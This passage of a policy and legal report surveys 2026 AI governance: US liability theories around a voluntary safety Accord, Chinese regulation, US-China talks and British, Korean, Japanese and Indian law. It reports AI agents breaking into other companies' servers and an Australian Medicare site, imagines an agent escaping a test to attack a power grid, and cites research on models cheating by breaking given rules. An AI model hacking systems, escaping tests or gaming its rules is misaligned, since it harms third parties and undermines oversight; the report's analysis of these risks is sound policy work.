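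To win a deception case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The signatories have made materiality easier to prove by writing that the four layers will give customers "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". Falsity is harder to prove, because a company could argue that "should" expressed an aspiration and that "committed" came without a deadline. The December dates are of limited help to the FTC, because the White House published them and the FTC would want a statement from the company itself. The FTC's best case would be against a developer that told its customers an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had.

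Even then, a first offence usually leads to an order rather than a fine. In 2011, for example, the FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking its privacy promises to users, and the company settled by accepting an order. It paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

The Trump administration has told the FTC to avoid legal theories that unduly burden AI innovation. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. A broken safety promise would fall into the second category. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the agency is already investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices.

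The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which need not involve a false statement. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, takes a narrow view of this power. He argued in a 2024 dissent that the FTC must prove substantial injury that people could not avoid, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. An AI agent's break-in to a company's servers might meet that test, since the company never chose to deal with the agent.

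#### Misleading investors

A false statement about safety could also amount to securities fraud. Investors who sue under the main federal anti-fraud rule have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important. They also have to show that they relied on the statement (courts often presume this for widely traded shares) and lost money when the truth came out. The SEC can sue without proving reliance or loss.

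Courts are sceptical of lawsuits based on general statements of good intentions. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who argued that the company had misled them by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The court called such a code "inherently aspirational". A judge could easily take the same view of the Accord. But a company would be making a false statement of fact if it wrote in its annual report that an outside auditor had tested its controls when none had.

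Prospectuses carry more legal risk for a company, because investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue it over an important misstatement in its registration documents without proving that it intended to mislead them. Martin's article mentions a leaked filing for Anthropic's planned share offering. Anything a company wrote about the Accord in such a filing would have to be accurate.

#### Contracts

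The Accord itself is probably not a contract. A court would look for signs that the parties meant to create legal obligations and for terms definite enough to enforce, but the Accord is voluntary and repeatedly uses "should". Even if it were a contract, customers wouldn't be parties to it.

Customers can write the Accord's terms into their own contracts with developers. A hospital buying access to a model could require a yearly outside audit, the right to read the results, and the right to cancel if the developer failed to fix a problem. To win damages, the hospital would have to prove a breach and a resulting loss, and developers often cap what a customer can recover. Large buyers can negotiate these terms more easily than small ones, which usually have to accept the developer's standard contract.

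The government can negotiate in a similar way when it has something a company wants. The law governing CFIUS requires its agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Companies accept those terms because the government could otherwise block their deals. The Accord's signatories made no enforceable commitments, and the government gave them nothing it could take back if they failed to comply.

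#### Reasonable care

Someone harmed by an AI system could use the Accord as evidence in a negligence suit against the developer. The claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused foreseeable harm. Courts often consider industry practice when deciding what care was reasonable. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Accord could become an industry standard that courts treat as custom. Autonomy Global's *Connected Robots, Connected Risk* (2026) describes a similar process in robotics, where nonbinding standards can influence courts and insurers.

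Following or departing from industry custom doesn't settle whether a developer took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm after their captains missed weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owners of these two responsible, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that followed the Accord could still lose if a judge or jury thought that reasonable care required more.

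The Accord would help a claimant most against a company that had done almost nothing. Leaders of six companies have called these controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", so it would be awkward for any of them to argue later that an audit was an unreasonable expense. The Accord would also be some evidence against a developer that never signed. The claimant would still have to prove that the missing control or audit would have prevented the harm, which could be difficult if nobody fully understood why the model behaved as it did. Courts also often refuse to award damages for negligence when the only loss was financial.

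A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Audits may also help claimants. A court can order a developer to hand over relevant internal documents, and an audit report warning of the fault that later caused the damage would be strong evidence of carelessness, though lawyers will try to keep some of these reports confidential. A developer with a clean report and a record of prompt repairs would have a better defence than one with no records.

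*Product liability*, a DT Next editorial, raises the possibility of strict liability for AI, the standard that applies to storing toxic chemicals. A developer would have to pay for harm its system caused even if it had been careful, so following the Accord would be no defence.

### Industry standards or a toothless text?

Cato favours the Accord because companies can revise industry standards faster than legislators can amend a statute, and because outside auditors may find faults before they hurt anyone. It also likes that companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits of frontier developers. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" and said that the audits should give people more confidence in the technology.

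Huang had argued shortly before the signing that companies did not need new laws to behave responsibly. Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein* reports that he sees safety as an engineering problem and thinks a company that isn't confident in a product should delay its release. Market pressure does protect customers, who can leave a developer whose product fails them. It protects other people less well, because a user may be satisfied with an agent that breaks into a stranger's server while doing what the user wanted.

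Developers have grown by spending on more capable models, and Martin objects that moving resources to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as one spent on capability. The Accord does not change that calculation, because it adds no cost for a failure. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Wheeler objects that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they have (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

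AI Central has the opposite worry, that the Accord might become law. The signatories would then have written rules that suit themselves and that smaller rivals could barely afford to follow. Cato, which likes the Accord much more, also worries that smaller companies had no say in it, and that the government has unlimited discretion. No one knows which agency would decide whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution, or what punishment a bad one would bring. A president could use that uncertainty against a company he disliked.

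American public companies choose and pay their own outside auditors, much as AI developers would under the Accord. They also have internal controls over their accounts and independent audit committees. But after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress wrote these arrangements into law in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act also created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison.

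## What has China said, what does its law require, and what has it agreed with the United States?

None of the six companies that signed the Accord is Chinese, and American officials who resist limits on AI often cite competition with China. China's leaders say more plainly than President Trump that people must keep control of AI. Chinese law also requires companies to assess most public chatbots and file them with a regulator before release, and US federal law has no such requirement. But those checks mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users. By early December 2026, China and the United States had not announced any limit on what their developers may build.

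### Always under human control

President Xi Jinping set out China's position on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also urged countries to keep improving their measures against loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

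Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and he did not propose slowing down. The Chinese text of his speech uses a stock official phrase about giving equal weight to development and security. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang used a similar image at Davos in January 2025, comparing AI to a car whose driver will not accelerate without working brakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, cites both speeches in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

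Xi did not use the Chinese word for superintelligence, 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*). He came closest when he asked how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think. His demand for human control therefore applies to every AI system, from homework apps to superintelligence, and developers cannot tell from it which systems would be too capable to build.

In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it would not in itself break any law.

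Xi wants countries to settle the rules together, with an important role for the United Nations. China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi described preparations for it in June 2026 (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*), and Xi announced its founding a month later. He presented it as a response to the needs of developing countries, and promised them 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years. His speech does not give WAICO the power to inspect developers or stop training runs.

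### What a company must do before release

China regulates AI through separate rules for particular services rather than a general statute. The most important for frontier developers are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or similar content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is the main enforcer.

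Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the CAC applies this broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The company screens its training data, tests the model's answers and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there test the model themselves before sending the file to Beijing. The procedure works much like a licence. By the end of 2024, the CAC had listed 302 services that had completed it.

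A 2024 technical document lists what the assessors look for. It covers 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a sample it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that avoids every difficult subject.

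The same document advises companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it sets no passing score for any of these abilities. If a Chinese company trained a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into hospital networks, it could probably complete the filing without anyone measuring that ability, as long as the chatbot built on the model handled the test questions properly. Using the model to break in would still be a crime under China's Criminal Law, which prohibits computer intrusion much as the American statute does.

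After release, providers must also stop illegal output, correct the model and report the problem to the authorities. If inspectors ask, providers must explain their training data and algorithms. This could matter for safety because it lets officials examine how a company built a model as well as how the model answers. The measures mostly rely on existing statutes for penalties. Where those statutes set none, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

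One of those statutes, the Cybersecurity Law, has contained an article on AI since 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives developers no new duties. The amendments that added the article also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the law to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but those fines enforce duties on network security and prohibited content.

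The rules on human-like interaction services, which took effect in July 2026, cover AI companions and similar products that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 required companies to tell users they were talking to a machine, remind them to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. It also barred companies from designing a product to make users dependent on it. The draft regulated a system's conduct more strictly than most rules do, but it addressed harm to the user and placed no extra duty on a company whose model could disable a power grid.

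### Research inside the company

The 2023 measures do not apply to companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a model, keep it in-house and use it to develop the next one without filing anything under the measures. This is a large gap for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones with little human involvement, because that process could happen entirely before a public release.

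Other rules cover some of this research. Since December 2023, institutions that do AI research in ethically sensitive areas have had to set up a review committee. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including projects to develop highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that endanger safety or health. This is probably the closest Chinese law comes to checking a dangerous system before it exists. However, the list of projects that need a second review has no category for frontier models, and the institution's own committee does the first review.

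| Rules | Whom they bind | Main duties | Dangerous capabilities | Internal research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Providers of services to the mainland public | Assessment, filing, control of illegal content | No required test | Exempt |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | The state | Support research, strengthen supervision | No limit | No duty on developers |
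| Human-like interaction rules (2026) | Providers of AI companions and similar services | Protect users from deception and dependence | Not addressed | Outside their scope |
| Ethics review measures (2023) | Institutions doing ethically sensitive research | Committee review, sometimes outside experts | Some highly autonomous systems | Covered |

Chinese officials can also act against a company without relying on any AI rule. In November 2020 regulators summoned Jack Ma, founder of the financial company Ant Group, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share offering, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to start. The government could probably halt a training run just as abruptly. But developers cannot know in advance where officials would step in, and foreign governments cannot tell whether China would stop a dangerous project or speed it up.

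### From Beijing to Shenzhen

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no substantive agreement in what the two governments published afterwards. More than two years passed without another round. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap remarkable, given how quickly AI was developing and the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems.

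Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Foreign Ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, met in New York. They discussed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's Commerce Ministry counts the AI discussion in that round of talks as the first session of a new dialogue.

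Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave Super Intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. But at the White House, Xi called on both countries to manage AI and keep it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

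The visit produced two agreements on AI, one to hold a regular dialogue and one to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

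The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that China neither confirmed nor denied this. When a reporter asked about the name, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. In the Chinese transcript carried by ifeng.com, 超级智能 ("superintelligence") appears only in the question, and the spokesperson courteously avoided adopting it by using the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. The dialogue is not a negotiation about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

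In a speech that Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said that they were establishing the incident channel, which suggests that it was not yet working. The next session of the dialogue was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

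Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

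Trump sounded more open to rules once they involved only China. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that he also told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the rules would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Neither leader published a list of the guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, by Trump's own account, the two men discussed superintelligence without defining it.

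The only guardrail anyone described concerns the armed forces. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This is broader than the 2024 understanding about human control of nuclear weapons, but how much broader depends on which phrase applies, since "any military decisions" would cover a program that chooses a supply route, while "major military actions" might not cover a single drone strike. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. No later agreement had emerged by early December.

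### A channel that nobody has to use

The September agreements apply to the two governments and do not bind developers in either country. The governments agreed to discuss risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel. The published wording does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or require either side to use the channel. No third party supervises the channel, and the only consequence for a government that stayed silent would be some loss of trust.

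The agreements are probably not a treaty either. The White House and the Chinese government issued separate announcements that used different names, which looks much more like a political understanding. The lack of a formal title would not rule out a treaty, because international courts look at substance rather than titles. In 1994 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were legally binding. But even if the agreements were a treaty, neither side could readily enforce them in court, because neither country accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. The understanding on military AI is weaker still, since it rests on one side's account of a conversation.

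A channel can be useful even if it isn't binding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and started attacking a power company in Guangdong, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might well think it was deliberate. In a quick call, American officials could explain that it was an accident and help Chinese engineers stop it. Both governments have reason to use the channel this way, because neither wants a software failure to start a military crisis. At the same summit, they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

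But the call depends on the American government knowing what happened, and no statute requires the immediate disclosure that the Super Intelligence Force demands. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but they mainly concern harm to networks in China and might not cover a Chinese AI agent that attacked a company abroad.

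Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries the people who can evaluate frontier models often lack political authority, while those with authority cannot evaluate the models. Bessent and He have authority, but they are trade negotiators. Tying AI to the trade talks gets it senior officials' attention, and could also let a dispute over tariffs or chips interrupt the AI dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November chip rules in the same week that the presidents met, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

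### Concern about safety, or a bid to write the rules?

China's leaders probably mean what they say about keeping AI under control. They have said it for years, to Chinese and foreign audiences, and the standards committee's warning about AI that copies itself and seeks power goes well beyond what diplomatic politeness would require. Zaobao reports that after the September summit, the state broadcaster said on one of its social media accounts that the two countries had to guard together against misuse and loss of control. The Communist Party also has a selfish reason to worry, because a government that checks chatbots for political reliability is unlikely to welcome a system it cannot switch off.

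Others see a campaign for influence. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". DW connects this remark with his promotion of China as the guarantor of fair access for developing countries. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at the conference. Each of those governments has a vote in the UN General Assembly. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China was moving towards the narrower American approach, which concentrates on safety and warnings between particular parties. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Sputnik's Chinese service.

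The two motives can coexist, and both appear in one paragraph of Xi's Shanghai speech. Right after demanding that AI stay under human control, he objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Fortune (2026) interprets this as a complaint about the American-led restrictions on China's access to advanced technology. Ending those restrictions would give Chinese developers more computing power, whether or not it made AI safer.

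China's law is better evidence of the government's priorities than its speeches are, because the law puts burdens on Chinese companies. The government makes them delay releasing a chatbot until it passes tests of its content. It has not required comparable tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape control. This suggests that the government's concern about dangerous capabilities, even if sincere, has not yet outweighed its wish to develop AI quickly. Xi's support for open-source AI suggests the same, because once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and neither the company nor the government can recall it.

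Bessent draws a different conclusion from China's conduct, telling CNBC that every AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Chinese models may well be dangerous, but he did not mention the American AI agents that had hacked into other companies that summer. Each government therefore has some reason to want limits on the other's laboratories, but neither has publicly offered to let the other inspect its own.

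## What have other governments and the United Nations said, and have they legislated?

The United States and China do not let each other's officials inspect their AI laboratories. British government experts test American models before release, but only because the developers allow it. In 2024, the United Kingdom promised a law on the most powerful models, but it has not introduced one. South Korea has passed a law that sets requirements for the largest models, but its fines are very small. Japan's AI law has no penalties, while India and Australia have relied mainly on older laws. The United Nations (UN) has so far produced debate and advice rather than rules.

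### Britain's promised bill

Rishi Sunak was among the first heads of government to speak publicly about superintelligence. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) described himself as "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. He also warned that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could "lose control of AI completely" through what people sometimes call "super intelligence" (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*). He didn't think anyone should lose sleep over this yet, and he was in no rush to regulate because he doubted that Parliament could write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood. Instead, he set up a government institute to test models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park a week after the speech.

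The Labour Party went further in its 2024 election manifesto, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). Labour won, and the new government repeated the promise in July 2024. Eighteen months later, a member of the House of Lords complained in a debate that there had been no consultation or draft law (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

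Ministers were noncommittal about superintelligence. In a government answer that January, they said its definition, and whether anyone could achieve it, were matters of ongoing debate (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). They said they would legislate "where necessary" but without stifling innovation (Westminster Brief, *AI Superintelligence*, 2026). By July they were promising a different kind of bill, a "regulation for growth Bill" meant to help the country profit from AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

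Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place at Cabinet meetings. But the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for such a bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. For example, if a hospital buys an AI system that discriminates against patients, the hospital bears most of the legal responsibility, even though it may have no means of finding the fault.

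Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee wants a new regulator to approve high-risk systems before release and have the power to order unsafe ones off the market. The committee also wants Parliament to prohibit the development of very powerful systems, such as AGI or superintelligence, that might evade human control. Its chair, Alex Sobel, had his own bill to ban superintelligence, but the government did not back it. The data protection regulator, however, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

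In November a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called for a law specifically for frontier developers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it warns that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage their risks. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But each company sets its own threshold for what is unsafe and judges for itself whether a model meets it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator that could demand independent checks, pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. These powers would apply while a company was still developing a model, a stage that China's rules on generative AI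 do not cover.

The government has not committed to any of this. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that, in its reply to the human rights committee, the government promised only to keep the present framework under review. In a September letter to the business committee's chair, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In an October speech, he told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI policy research body, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

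### Burnham's line in the sand

Burnham himself was much more urgent on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. He said nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans will always keep control of AI systems, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

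Burnham was relying on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes their view that the available safety techniques had "significant limitations" and might not work on much more capable systems. Their claim is more cautious than Burnham's tipping point, because they said only that they had no reliable evidence that control would hold, not that it would fail.

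Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November. He has proposed four guardrails for it:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
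4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first rule would govern the systems themselves. It would be demanding, because AISI has just told the prime minister that nobody can show current techniques will meet it for much stronger models. The second and third would govern process, and Parliament could enact them without waiting for the G20.

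A compact of this kind would probably be a voluntary commitment between governments. The G20 has no court or inspectors, and it works by consensus, so any member could block or weaken the text. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed international guardrails. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until November 2027 to act. His government plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and he has asked developers to be transparent in the meantime.

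One reasonable argument for starting with other countries is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British ban on a dangerous training run would not stop one in Texas. The Cabinet Office made a similar point when it rejected amendments from members of the Lords that would have let a minister, as a last resort, order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre that threatened a catastrophe. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop anyone developing or misusing a system elsewhere.

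That is true, but it is only a reason not to rely on a shutdown power alone. If a dangerous agent were running in a data centre outside Manchester, a minister might well want to turn that data centre off. Britain also has more influence than its share of frontier developers suggests. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling any frontier model in the country, wherever the developer trained it. An American company could withdraw from Britain rather than comply, but it would lose a large market.

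The peer who complained in January had a stronger objection to the government's focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. Rules on use depend on somebody controlling the system. They suit a bank's loan-scoring program, but would do little about a superintelligence that its own developer could not control.

### An institute without powers and a bill about victims

AISI has no statutory powers, so it cannot make a company hand over a model, publish a test result or delay a release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that developers deal with it voluntarily. Both committees want Parliament to change this, though in different ways. The human rights committee would establish AISI in law and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing. The business committee would keep AISI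 as a source of technical evidence and give enforcement to a separate regulator, so that AISI would not have to punish the developers whose cooperation it needs for research.

AISI has still done useful work without those powers. Its researchers have studied what they call cheating, when a model pursues a goal outside its task or breaks rules it was given. Their findings suggest that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect. AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press. Developers have some reason to cooperate, since outside testers may find flaws they have missed. But a developer that suspects its model would fail is the least certain to cooperate, even though its cooperation matters most.

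The closest thing to new British law on AI incidents is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in early December. It would require providers of essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and it would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. Regulators could impose larger fines for breaches. If an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a British hospital, the bill would require the hospital to report the attack but not the company whose agent had escaped, even though the company would know far more about what the agent was doing. Ministers are considering how to identify and report AI incidents and near misses, but Polo warned that even this might apply only to the "victims".

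The bill didn't cover government departments either. In November a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. His government responded by promising, in an amendment, to review whether the new rules should apply to government services.

Some older British laws already bind AI companies. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority reminded businesses that consumer law applies to AI products, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to British customers. The authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, which probably influenced Meta's decision. The penalty protects an agent's buyers from misleading claims and unfair terms, but does little for anyone else the agent harms.

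### South Korea, Japan and India

#### South Korea

South Korea's President Lee Jae Myung told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI was like a tiger cub, which could grow into a beast that devours people or into a lovable companion. He also wants his country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, reflects both his caution and his ambition. Much of the Act commits the government to supporting research, data centres and start-ups, but it also imposes duties on companies.

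The safety duties apply to developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 calculations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required American developers to report to the government. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing a quadrillion calculations a second, would take about 46 days to reach that level. A system must also meet further conditions set out in the implementing decree. Developers of systems that qualify must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act applies to foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in Korea.

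These rules govern process, and the Act sets no limit on how dangerous a system may be. If a developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry can order it to stop or correct the breach. The developer faces a fine only if it disobeys that order. The maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a frontier developer could earn in minutes. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so they were unlikely before late January 2027.

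The orders may matter more than the fines. A company that ignored one would be openly defying the government of a country where it wants customers. Korean officials would also have a statutory basis for looking into the company's safety work, which British officials lack. The Act does not cover systems that serve only national defence or security.

#### Japan

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act suits the stated goal of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government, which is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The Act created a national AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a plan. Companies must cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't.

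Japanese officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then give the companies involved guidance or advice. A developer that rejected the advice would risk bad publicity and perhaps the loss of the government's goodwill. This can work in Japan, where companies often follow non-binding official guidance, but it is less reliable with a foreign developer that has few staff or customers there. Other Japanese laws, including the one against unauthorised computer access, carry criminal penalties whether or not the offender used AI.

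#### India

In February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted an AI summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. He argued that countries should give AI freedom but keep it under human command, and compared it to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the choice to the driver. The comparison fits a chatbot better than an agent that runs for hours without supervision.

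More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It deals largely with sharing AI's benefits, including access to computing power and skills, and its commitments are voluntary, which partly explains the broad support. The United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier, though it was also voluntary.

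India's government decided in November 2025 that it did not need a separate AI law for the time being. It has since tightened its rules for online platforms, which must label AI-generated images, audio and video, but those rules don't limit how capable a model may be. India's older Information Technology Act could be more useful if an AI system broke into a computer. It lets the computer's owner claim compensation from a person who accesses it without permission, and makes the access a crime only if that person acted dishonestly or fraudulently. The owner would still have to show that the developer or user, rather than the software alone, had accessed the computer.

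### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare files

Australia had to deal with such a case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a health department website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and gained access to "both public and non-public files". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September and called it "obviously unacceptable", according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

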